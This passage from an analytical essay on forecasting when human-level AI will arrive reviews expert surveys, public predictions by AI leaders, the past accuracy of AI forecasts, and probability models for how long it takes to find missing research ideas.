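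Grace and colleagues averaged all the respondents' curves year by year, and their main estimate is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%. That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey, and 2047 in the 2023 survey, when 1,714 people answered the question. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

The two wordings gave very different dates. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for dates put even odds on HLMI within 17 years, while those who were given dates and asked for probabilities put even odds on it within 34 years. Respondents were assigned a wording at random, so knowledge of AI can't explain the difference. Grace and colleagues don't know which wording is more accurate, so they weighted both equally to get 2047, which falls between the separate estimates of about 2040 and 2057. The shift since 2022 is more reliable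 than the date itself, because even the longer estimate of 34 years was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

### Every task or every occupation?

Grace and colleagues also asked about the full automation of labour, which they defined as the point when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. These are the combined forecasts for both milestones:

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
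|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) should also be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Yet in 2023 the date by which researchers gave even odds of full automation was 69 years later than their date for HLMI. Grace and colleagues conclude that, insofar as the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that the difference in wording changed people's answers.

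They also suggest more specific explanations. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were computing and mathematical jobs, followed by jobs in science. Somebody who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than somebody who has read only the words "every task".

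Respondents may also have considered when employers would actually replace people, although they were told to ignore this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* wrongly describes the full automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, so the question is easy to misread in this way.

If respondents were forecasting adoption, 2047 is the better guide to what they believe about AI's abilities. If they overlooked the hardest tasks until something reminded them, 2116 is closer to their considered opinion. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, but another of its results counts against 2116. The median respondent gave an 80% chance of explosive technological progress within 30 years of HLMI, and it's hard to see why machines would still be unable to do some jobs for decades after such progress.

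### What a single median hides

Suppose the respondent who answered 5, 17 and 39 years is joined by a more sceptical one who answers 21, 67 and 156. The average of their curves reaches a 50% probability of HLMI after about 31 years, but the first respondent gives it an 82% chance by then and the second gives it 18%. The average would reach 50% at the same time if both respondents had given HLMI exactly a 50% chance within 31 years.

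Both are also very unsure. The first person's dates for a 10% and a 90% chance are 34 years apart, and the second's are 135 years apart. A median shows neither this uncertainty nor the disagreement between them.

The survey's combined forecast has the same problem. It gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, but this could mean that nearly everyone thought it unlikely or that a small minority thought it almost certain. Grace and colleagues plotted a random selection of individual curves to show how widely they varied. They also warn against taking the narrower band around the 2023 average as a sign of closer agreement. A larger sample made the average more precise, but respondents did not agree more than before.

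Many respondents seem not to have realised how much they disagreed. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much their view of when HLMI would arrive differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". Some of the disagreement is regional, as people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. Years of experience and number of citations made no significant difference to the forecasts, so there is no sign that the most established researchers have information that others lack.

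The survey didn't ask which ideas HLMI would need. In the closest question, respondents estimated how much slower progress would have been over the previous decade if the field had had only half as much of some input. They thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least.

This is compatible with AAAI's finding that most respondents doubted scaling, because a researcher can believe that cheap computing drove the last decade's progress and that further progress will take new ideas. The answers about the five inputs are rough, though. Respondents thought all five mattered substantially, and so many of them answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

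The survey's results can seem newer than they are because a journal published them in October 2025, two years after Grace and colleagues collected the answers. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still described the survey as the most recent large survey of experts.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Newer dates come from a smaller group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025. The institute, which studies how to make better predictions, plans to ask the panel new questions every month for three years. Because many of the same people answer each time, a change in the results is more likely to mean that people changed their minds than that different people answered.

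The panel's experts are not all AI researchers. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises answers from 277 of them: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. LEAP also surveys more than a thousand members of the public and about 60 superforecasters, people whose predictions in earlier tournaments, mostly about world politics, were unusually accurate. The institute weights the public's answers to match the US population, but most of these participants took part keenly in earlier studies, so they may follow the news more closely than average.

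A median forecast does not show how much the experts disagree or how uncertain each of them is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper that introduced the panel, attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and the other half to the uncertainty each person expressed.

LEAP asked about AGI in its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as a person doing the same work. A footnote describes the milestone differently, as beating the top human performance on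 the vast majority of non-physical work.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Headlines about a median of 2050 omit that assumption. If we treat these figures as one person's forecast, the overall chance of AGI is 20% by 2039 and 40% (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050, and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

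We might expect LEAP's date to be earlier than the HLMI date of 2047, because its panelists answered two and a half years later, after a great deal of progress, and their definition of AGI excludes physical work and allows a machine to cost more than a person. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 50% chance of reaching a still easier milestone by around 2040 to 2050.

The mix of people probably explains part of the difference, since more than half of LEAP's experts are economists or work at think tanks. The wording of the question may explain another part. Panelists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, which could be years after somebody built it. Questions like this are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its account of an earlier question, which had asked panelists to predict each other's answers, after readers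 of its *Introducing LEAP* objected.

Superforecasters also gave AGI an 80% chance this century, and their median date was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. The groups differed more on when AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. Superforecasters expected this by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2037.

This reverses an earlier pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers a wave from November and December 2025, in which experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to most questions. Where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress.

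The superforecasters seem to have changed their minds more than the experts or the public since the panel began. LEAP twice asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, nine months apart, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts' average rose less, from 7.86 to 8.06, but remained slightly higher, and the public's barely moved from 7.18. Superforecasters often revise their forecasts when new evidence appears, and this may be an example.

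In the eighth wave, LEAP also asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, the question most relevant to missing ideas. The institute's article on the wave mentions this question but doesn't report the answers. If many panelists named a new learning method, their answers would connect their dates to a particular gap much better than AAAI's survey can.

The next two waves focused on the consequences of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes, cybercrime and the decline of democracy, and the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers possible benefits such as longer lives.

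### Researchers who name both a gap and a date

Some well-known researchers have said both what is missing and when they expect AGI. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" AGI and said that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs" to get there (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He still gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, and said it was "five to 10 years" away.

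These two dates are hard to reconcile. If "within the decade" means by the end of 2030, there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives before the five-to-ten-year range begins. If it means within the next ten years, there is a 50% chance that AGI takes longer than the range allows. Hassabis gave both figures at public events and probably didn't intend either as an exact forecast, but other people quote them as if he did.

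He listed more than one or two gaps, including learning from a few examples, learning continually, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. Perhaps he thinks a single breakthrough would close several of these gaps, or that ordinary improvements will close some of them. A better way of learning from experience, for instance, might help with the first three. He didn't explain how he got from the list to the date.

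Hassabis also set a high standard for AGI, which he said must have all the cognitive abilities of people, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. He thought AI would have to come up with important conjectures of its own, and that this was much harder than proving other people's.

A year before Davos, Hassabis said that AGI was probably three to five years away and named several of the same gaps, including memory and planning. His range therefore moved from about 2028–2030 to about 2031–2036 during a year in which AI improved quickly. He may have had new doubts about the gaps, or he may just have worded his estimate differently.

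Ilya Sutskever gave a wider range in the November 2025 interview where he said that models generalise far worse than people. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person, and then to become superhuman, was five to 20 years away. A range this wide seems reasonable for someone who thinks an important principle is missing. But Sutskever also said he had ideas about what the principle was, so he may be unsure how long it will take to make those ideas work as well as how long it will take to find the principle.

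Yann LeCun is more certain about what AI is missing than about when it will be found. According to Kahn, he told an audience at Davos that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence, and that AI needed a world model learned from the real world. He called this "the next AI revolution" but didn't say when it would be complete. About two years earlier, he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that human-level AI would take at least a decade. LeCun believes he has already found the right approach, so his date depends mostly on how quickly his new company and others can develop it.

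Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expects AGI to need more breakthroughs than Hassabis does, but smaller ones. *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* quotes him telling Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", and reports that a few days later he said he had meant this as a spiritual statement. He said that AGI would still require "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" but probably not a big one. The two men may be describing much of the same work. If good long-term memory takes 20 modest improvements, Hassabis could count them together as one breakthrough, while Altman could count each of them separately.

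Dario Amodei, who thinks new methods matter little compared with computing power and data, gave the earliest dates at Davos. He said AI would be able to do the work of all software developers within a year, and Nobel-level research in several fields within two. Amodei thinks the least is missing and gives the earliest date, Hassabis is in the middle, and LeCun thinks the most is missing and has given the latest date. We would expect this pattern if beliefs about missing ideas determined people's dates. But a few famous people are a poor sample, and three of them run companies that raise money partly on the promise of AGI, while LeCun's company depends on investors who think the others are wrong.

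Their dates also refer to different milestones. An AI could match Amodei's description of a Nobel-level researcher without being able to learn a new job as a person does or meet Hassabis's standard for art. Some of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive would disappear if everyone forecast the same milestone.

The pattern has also weakened since January. Dwarkesh Patel and the AI Futures Project both moved their dates earlier in November because AI was speeding up AI research, although Patel still thinks models lack basic learning abilities. LEAP's panelists gave their AGI dates in the spring, months before METR's report on Anthropic. If the panelists find the evidence of a speed-up as convincing as Patel does, their dates could move much earlier even if their views about what AI lacks stay the same.

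## How far can researchers' forecasts and intuitions be trusted?

Since the 1950s, researchers have been predicting when human-level AI would arrive, and many of the predicted dates have passed. The field's founders famously expected it far too soon. More recently, AI has reached several milestones much earlier than most forecasters expected, so we can't assume that AI takes longer than people think.

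### The founders' dates

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, tracked down many early predictions and read them in context. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that a machine would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected such a machine around 1994, give or take ten years, so his estimate had slipped by 16 years in eight years.

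John McCarthy may have started out as an optimist too. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. McCarthy may have later come to believe that AI was missing ideas partly because he had seen that early optimism prove wrong.

Some stories about this period are exaggerated. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong. Researchers as a whole seem to have been more cautious than the famous quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, but 42% thought it would take more than 50, which was correct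 by almost any definition of human-level AI.

### Is AI always 20 years away?

People often joke that AI is always about 20 years away. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) seemed to confirm this with a collection of 95 dated predictions. It reported that 34% of experts' predictions and 39% of non-experts' put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and that predictions which had already failed showed much the same pattern. It concluded that experts did no better than non-experts and might well be repeating old mistakes.

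Both comparisons were faulty. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently instead used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction, such as by appealing to expert authority. As a result, Good and several others counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title and pointed out that Grace could find the error because the data were public.

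When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those by people who worked on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. The joke therefore fits AGI researchers much better than the field as a whole.

The comparison with failed predictions has a subtler problem, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, people split evenly between saying that AI was 10, 20 and 30 years away. By the end of 2010, six of these nine groups of predictions would have failed, and three of the six would be ten-year predictions. If people keep making the same predictions, short ones are over-represented among the failures, because many of the long ones haven't had time to fail. So if the failed predictions look like the whole collection, people's predictions must have changed over time.

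AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned-up version of the dataset with 65 predictions. The median prediction put AI 30 years away, and all six predictions from before 1980 put it less than 30 years away. That would happen by chance only about once in 64 times, so the early predictions probably were more optimistic, although six is a very small sample.

Armstrong and Sotala's simplest observation still holds after these corrections. Experts' dates were often 50 years apart, so most of them had to be badly wrong. They also distinguished "grind" from insight. People can estimate fairly well how long a large amount of known work will take, but not when somebody will have an unexpected idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, and they took its age as a hint that it wouldn't be proved soon. It was proved 14 years later, with the help of a kind of AI that did not exist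 when they wrote.

### Forecasts and outcomes

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked specialists and superforecasters to predict near and distant events and gave them four months to discuss their reasons. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. The table compares some of the tournament's forecasts with older and newer ones.

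| Made in | Event | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | By 1967 (Simon) | 1997 |
| 1962 | A machine sets off an explosion in science | 1978 (Good) | Had not happened by then |
| 2022 | AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | July 2025 |
| 2022 | Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 | $4.50 per kg (superforecasters), $3.50 (experts) | $7.50 |
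| 2025 | Best score on a test of fixing real software, mid-2025 | 85% (*AI 2027*) | 74.5% |
| 2025 | OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $20 billion |

The tournament also included three tests of AI's mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and the models scored much higher than most people expected on all of them. Across these tests and the Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. These errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones, because the same improvement in language models produced all four results.

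The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters, but it's not clear that they knew more. They also expected faster progress in climate technology, and this made their forecasts for hydrogen less accurate. Perhaps specialists are simply more hopeful about technology, which happened to help them on AI. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

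The 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI looks better at first. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the survey's predicted dates for particular tasks with what had happened by 2023. The experts had predicted six milestones too early and six too late, the even split expected of good median forecasts. Only one outcome fell outside their 90% ranges, which was AI's failure to beat people at the video game Angry Birds.

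That count stopped before AI's successes in advanced mathematics. The median respondent in 2016 did not expect AI to routinely prove new theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals until about 2060, almost the same date as for HLMI. Respondents evidently thought that a machine that could do this could do nearly everything else. By November 2026 AI had settled the exponent of matrix multiplication and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it was still poor at editing video. Respondents were wrong about both the date and the order in which abilities would arrive.

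People who expect rapid progress have made mistakes in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they had forecast were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. By November, the same group was surprised by how much AI was speeding up research. Forecasts one year ahead seem more reliable. Epoch AI judged in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that the median forecast was mostly accurate on tests related to AI research.

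In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, so we can't use it to judge whose long-range forecasts to believe. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that continued the existing trend, although taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

### When intuition deserves trust

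Daniel Kahneman became known for studying errors of judgment, and Gary Klein for studying experts, such as firefighters, who make good decisions without comparing options. They expected to disagree about when to trust a professional's intuition, but after working on the question together for several years, they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets two conditions for trusting intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback.

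Nurses in one study could tell that a premature baby had an infection before the blood test was positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Infections produce early signs, and the nurses had seen many babies and soon found out which ones were ill. Someone who picks stocks gets feedback too, but the price already reflects any public information that would help. People can learn a pattern even if it doesn't always hold. A good poker player often loses a hand but has still learned to recognise a good bet.

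Kahneman and Klein warn that feeling confident is a poor sign of being right. They also found that expertise usually covers only some of a professional's work. An auditor, for example, may be very good at checking unpaid bills and much worse at spotting fraud. An AI researcher's intuitions likewise need to be checked separately for each question.

**Will this experiment work?** Researchers have the best chance of developing skill at this kind of forecast, since they run many small experiments and often see the results within days. Even so, experts did poorly in a 2025 test by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, which gave them pairs of research ideas from published papers and asked which had performed better. In language processing, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing, while a language model trained on earlier results was right 64.4% of the time. The model's success suggests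 that reliable cues exist and that the experts hadn't learned them. Researchers might do better on their own experiments, where they know the details and have had more practice. Nobody gets much practice with the largest training runs, because even a leading company does so few.

Anyone can check what today's model gets wrong. It's harder to judge what a larger one will get wrong, because each generation also brings changes in training and software, and a cue that worked last year may stop working. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. New models let him correct himself quickly. Someone who says no amount of scaling will ever produce human-level AI gets no such correction, because there is always a larger model to try.

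People also tend to answer an easier question in place of a hard one. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a student who could read fluently at four. Asked to guess her university grades, most people choose grades as impressive as her early reading, though the two are only weakly related. A researcher asked whether scaling will lead to AGI may similarly base the answer on a silly mistake a chatbot made that week.

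Neither condition holds for predicting when somebody will find a missing idea. Each idea is found only once, a researcher may see two or three important ones in a career, and nobody knows of signs that reliably appear a few years beforehand. The closest case in the paper is long-range political forecasting, where highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. A researcher who is already testing a candidate idea is better placed, because she can see whether the results are improving. But the confidence she has earned in her own experiments can easily carry over to predicting a date for AGI, which she has had no practice doing.

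When the available evidence is only weakly predictive, simple formulas tend to do at least as well as experts, largely because formulas always treat the same evidence the same way. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, in which formulas did better than professionals in 63, about equally well in 65 and worse in eight. A simple formula might therefore predict when AGI will arrive better than a researcher's intuition.

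### Hanson's rule

Robin Hanson, an economist who used to work in AI, proposed such a rule in *AI Progress Estimate* (2012). He asks experienced researchers how far their own subfield has come towards human-level ability in the last 20 years. This is closer to what they know than the date of AGI, and they have watched it happen. If they have covered a fraction *f* of the distance in *T* years and the pace stays constant, the whole journey takes

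*T* / *f*

At a constant pace, a subfield that has come 10% of the way in 20 years needs 200 years in all, so it has 180 left. If it has come only 5% of the way, it needs 400 years and has 380 left.

Hanson put his own subfield, which applies probability theory to AI, at 5 to 10%. Over the next five years he asked about 15 other people. Melanie Mitchell gave 5% for reasoning by analogy, and Aaron Dollar gave less than 1% for robotic grasping. Francesca Rossi, who later led AAAI's panel, said 10%, with progress slowing. In constraint satisfaction, which means finding solutions that obey a set of rules, one researcher said machines had already passed people 20 years earlier, and another said they had matched people then and were now ahead.

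Language provides the clearest test of these forecasts. In 2013, Claire Cardie estimated that the field had come 20% of the way to human-level ability in the previous 20 years, which implies reaching it in 2093 at the same pace. Henry Kautz's estimate in 2016 was 10%, which implies 2196. Within the following decade, language models became so good that serious researchers now argue about whether they are already generally intelligent.

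Hanson's rule also gives very different answers depending on who takes part. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied it to his interviews and to the 2016 expert survey, counting the years from 2020:

| Who answered | Median years to human level |
|---|---|
| Hanson's interviewees | 372 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield (8 people) | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 86 |
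| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 24 |

Acceleration could explain much of this pattern, and 67% of respondents to the 2016 survey said progress was speeding up. Suppose a field covered 10% of the distance to its goal in 20 years, with its pace doubling every five years. If the doubling continues, the field will cover the other 90% in about 16 years. A veteran who applied the rule would forecast 180 years. A colleague who joined for only the last five years would have seen the field cover 5.6% of the distance that remained when she arrived, and would forecast 84 years. Both would have described the past correctly. Newcomers may also overrate recent progress, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

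If progress depended on computing power, its pace would probably change. A dollar bought several hundred times as much computing in 2012 as in 1992. If every 10% of the distance required another increase of that size, the remaining 90% would require nine more, which multiply to a factor of more than 10²³. Anyone who finds that absurd has reason to doubt either the 10% estimate or the constant pace. Language models improved so much partly because developers scaled them up, which would count against a reply from Hanson that ideas were the bottleneck and computing power mattered less.

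AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggests another reason researchers' dates for AGI are much earlier than the rule implies. Researchers may expect a few fast-growing subfields to produce the whole range of human skills, without every subfield having to get there separately. Something like this happened with language models, when one method took over work in translation, programming and question answering. Robotic grasping has been slower, so the rule may still be a useful warning about physical work.

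A more basic difficulty is that researchers who don't know which ideas are missing can't say what share of the work is done, because they don't know how much work there is. A field could be at 10% for decades and then finish within a few years of one discovery, or it could appear to be at 90% and stay there.

### No fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, thinks that even people about to make a discovery often can't tell how close it is. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he argues that AGI could still seem decades away to most experts a few years before it arrives. He describes an experiment in which a room slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. A fire alarm lets people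 leave without feeling foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, and Yudkowsky argues that no such signal will come before AGI.

One of his historical examples is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years. The brothers flew in 1903. Wilbur told this story in a 1908 speech and added that he had avoided predictions ever since. But he made the remark after a disappointing summer of glider tests, so it may have reflected discouragement more than a considered forecast. That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel and measured for themselves how different wings behaved, and a few months of these experiments made his estimate obsolete.

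The essay also says that in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he built the first reactor. According to a colleague, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when pressed, put the chance at 10%. Events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten, so this example is weaker evidence against expert forecasts than it seems.

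Yudkowsky has elsewhere used the case of Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who in September 1933 dismissed hopes of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". The historian Richard Rhodes reports that the next day Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction while crossing a London street. But Szilard did not know of any element that would sustain such a reaction. Chemists in Berlin found the first evidence of uranium fission in December 1938, and the first reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after Szilard had the idea. Rutherford was right that the methods he knew would not produce useful energy, but he did not foresee what other people would discover.

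These stories show that good scientists can be very wrong about imminent discoveries, but they can't show how often this happens, because people remember a pessimistic forecast mainly when a discovery soon disproves it. Simon and Good were also insiders, and their forecasts were too optimistic.

Experts' sense of how far away a discovery is seems to tell us little. Suppose a discovery has a 10% chance of arriving within five years, and experts would call it decades away 80% of the time if it were that close and 95% of the time if it weren't. Hearing them call it decades away should then lower our estimate only to 8.6%. Similarly, if experts often feel that AGI is close when it is far away, a general feeling among them that it is close should only slightly raise the chance we give to that.

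Specific forecasts are more useful. Yudkowsky describes asking a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, pronoun questions designed to test common sense. Programs reached 90% in mid-2019, apparently a few months after the two years ended. The panellist was right, but by a much smaller margin than "very confident" suggests.

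### Incentives, selection and inside knowledge

People who volunteer a date in public are an unrepresentative sample of researchers. In the cleaned-up collection of predictions, AI Impacts found that surveys give dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people, though only about half of the comparisons showed a clear difference. Among predictions made since 2000, AGI researchers gave a median date of 2033, and other AI researchers gave 2051. People who think AGI is near have more reason to work on it, and people who work on it can raise money more easily if others also think it is near. The data can't show how much of the 18-year gap comes from each.

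Researchers don't seem to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, despite a popular suspicion that they do so in the hope that it will save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could check fell within five years of the person's expected death, and AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted time to AI.

It therefore seems reasonable to move researchers' publicly forecast dates somewhat later, but not to ignore them. Adding ten years made sense when people typically predicted 20 to 40 years. It would be arbitrary for the dates Dario Amodei gave at Davos, which were only one or two years away, and it is better to check those against what happens.

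Insiders do have advantages in forecasting over short periods. Staff at the leading companies use models that nobody else has seen, and much of the evidence METR found most informative about Anthropic is still secret. New evidence can also change a well-informed person's mind quickly. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30% in a single update, and calls these guesses unstable. If a few months of results can nearly double an estimate, seeing those results a few months early is a large advantage.

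Inside knowledge helps less in judging the limits of a whole approach, since people who have built their careers on a method may be slow to see its faults. The most substantial early criticism of AI came from a philosopher, Hubert Dreyfus, while many of the field's leaders were promising quick success. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes his criticism among its five case studies. Picking the right critic is much easier 50 years later. Muehlhauser guesses that he would have found Dreyfus persuasive at the time, but admits he can't be confident of this.

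An insider's forecast deserves the most weight when it includes a specific result and a deadline, as Sholto Douglas's prediction about continual learning did. He was well placed to know what the companies were trying, and was forecasting progress on a known problem within a year. Even so, with less than four weeks of 2026 left, his prediction had not clearly come true.

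## How can views about missing ideas be turned into a timeline?

John McCarthy thought that if AI needs new fundamental ideas, nobody can predict when it will reach human level. A similar argument came up in online debates about *AI 2027*. The simpler of the two models behind that scenario extended a trend in METR's measurements of the longest software tasks AI can complete, judged by how long the tasks take people. Some critics objected that extending a trend makes sense only if the remaining work is engineering. If theoretical insights are missing, they argued, a trend can't be used to predict when somebody will have them, and the best anyone can do is a memoryless distribution, in which the chance of a discovery in the next year stays the same no matter how long people have been looking.

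### Odds for an unpredictable discovery

A memoryless distribution describes an event, such as the decay of a radioactive atom, that is equally likely to happen at any moment, however long people have waited for it. Suppose one idea is missing, and researchers find ideas of that kind at an average rate *r* of one every four years, or 0.25 a year. The chance of finding it in any given month is then about 0.25 ÷ 12, or 2.1%, and the chance of finding nothing for 60 months is about 28%. As the intervals get shorter than a month, the chance of finding nothing in *t* years approaches e^(−*rt*), which is 29% for five years. The chance that somebody finds the idea within five years is therefore 71%.

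The chance of making the discovery in the first year is 22%, and it stays at 22% for each later year if nobody has made the discovery by then. At the start, however, later years are less likely to be the year of the discovery, because somebody may already have made it. The chance is 22% for the first year, 17% for the second and 13% for the third.

A memoryless distribution is therefore a timeline, because it assigns a probability to every year, even though it can't identify the year of the discovery. In this case, it gives a 50% chance of a discovery within 2.8 years. The main difficulty is choosing the rate.

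The critics also went too far in saying that nobody can do better. The wait is memoryless only if exactly one idea is missing and everyone knows the rate of discovery. If the rate is uncertain, each year without a discovery is evidence that the rate is low, so the estimated chance of a discovery in the next year should fall. If AGI needs several ideas in a fixed order, finding the early ones makes it more likely that the last will come soon.

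Trends may still be useful, because they may already reflect a supply of new ideas. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, the researchers Tsvi and Abram debate this. Tsvi believes that a strong mind requires many algorithmic ideas that people don't have, and asks what justifies the assumption that AI's success will keep spreading from familiar tasks to novel ones. Abram replies that developers have already changed their methods twice, with chat training in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024, and that each change raised the limit on what AI could achieve. A trend line of AI's abilities over those years would therefore include the effects of both changes. Abram adds that developers can fail and try again as often as they like, so they can deal with obstacles one at a time.

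Two successful changes are weak evidence for a third, especially if the next idea has to be deeper. But knowing that a trend must end doesn't tell us when. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of UN forecasters who repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates in certain countries would level off, but the rates kept falling. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* argued that straight lines on graphs did not justify expecting AGI before 2030, and its author added in 2026, "It looks like I was wrong!" A forecaster can give trends some weight and still assign some probability to their stalling because an idea is missing.

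### Waiting for several ideas

Suppose AGI needs *n* more ideas, and people can find them only in sequence because each depends on the one before. If ideas arrive at a steady average rate *r*, the chance of finding exactly *k* of them in *t* years is e^(−*rt*)(*rt*)^*k*/*k*!, which is known as the Poisson distribution. The search is unfinished if researchers have found any number from 0 to *n* − 1. Subtracting the chances of all those outcomes from 1 gives the chance that the waiting time *T* is no longer than *t*:

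P(*T* ≤ *t*) = 1 − Σ e^(−*rt*)(*rt*)^*k*/*k*!, with *k* running from 0 to *n* − 1

If two ideas are missing and researchers find one every four years on average, *rt* for a five-year period is 1.25. The chance of finding neither idea in that time is 28.7% and the chance of finding only the first is 35.8%, which leaves about a 36% chance of finding both.

Nobody knows *n*, but a forecaster can weight each possible value and average the results. The weights and rates in this table are illustrative. The last three columns show the chance of finding every missing idea within five years.

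| Missing ideas | Weight | One idea every four years | One idea every two years | A separate search for each idea, all at once, at the original rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One | 30% | 71% | 92% | 71% |
| Two | 30% | 36% | 71% | 51% |
| Four | 20% | 4% | 24% | 26% |
| Weighted average | | 53% | 74% | 62% |

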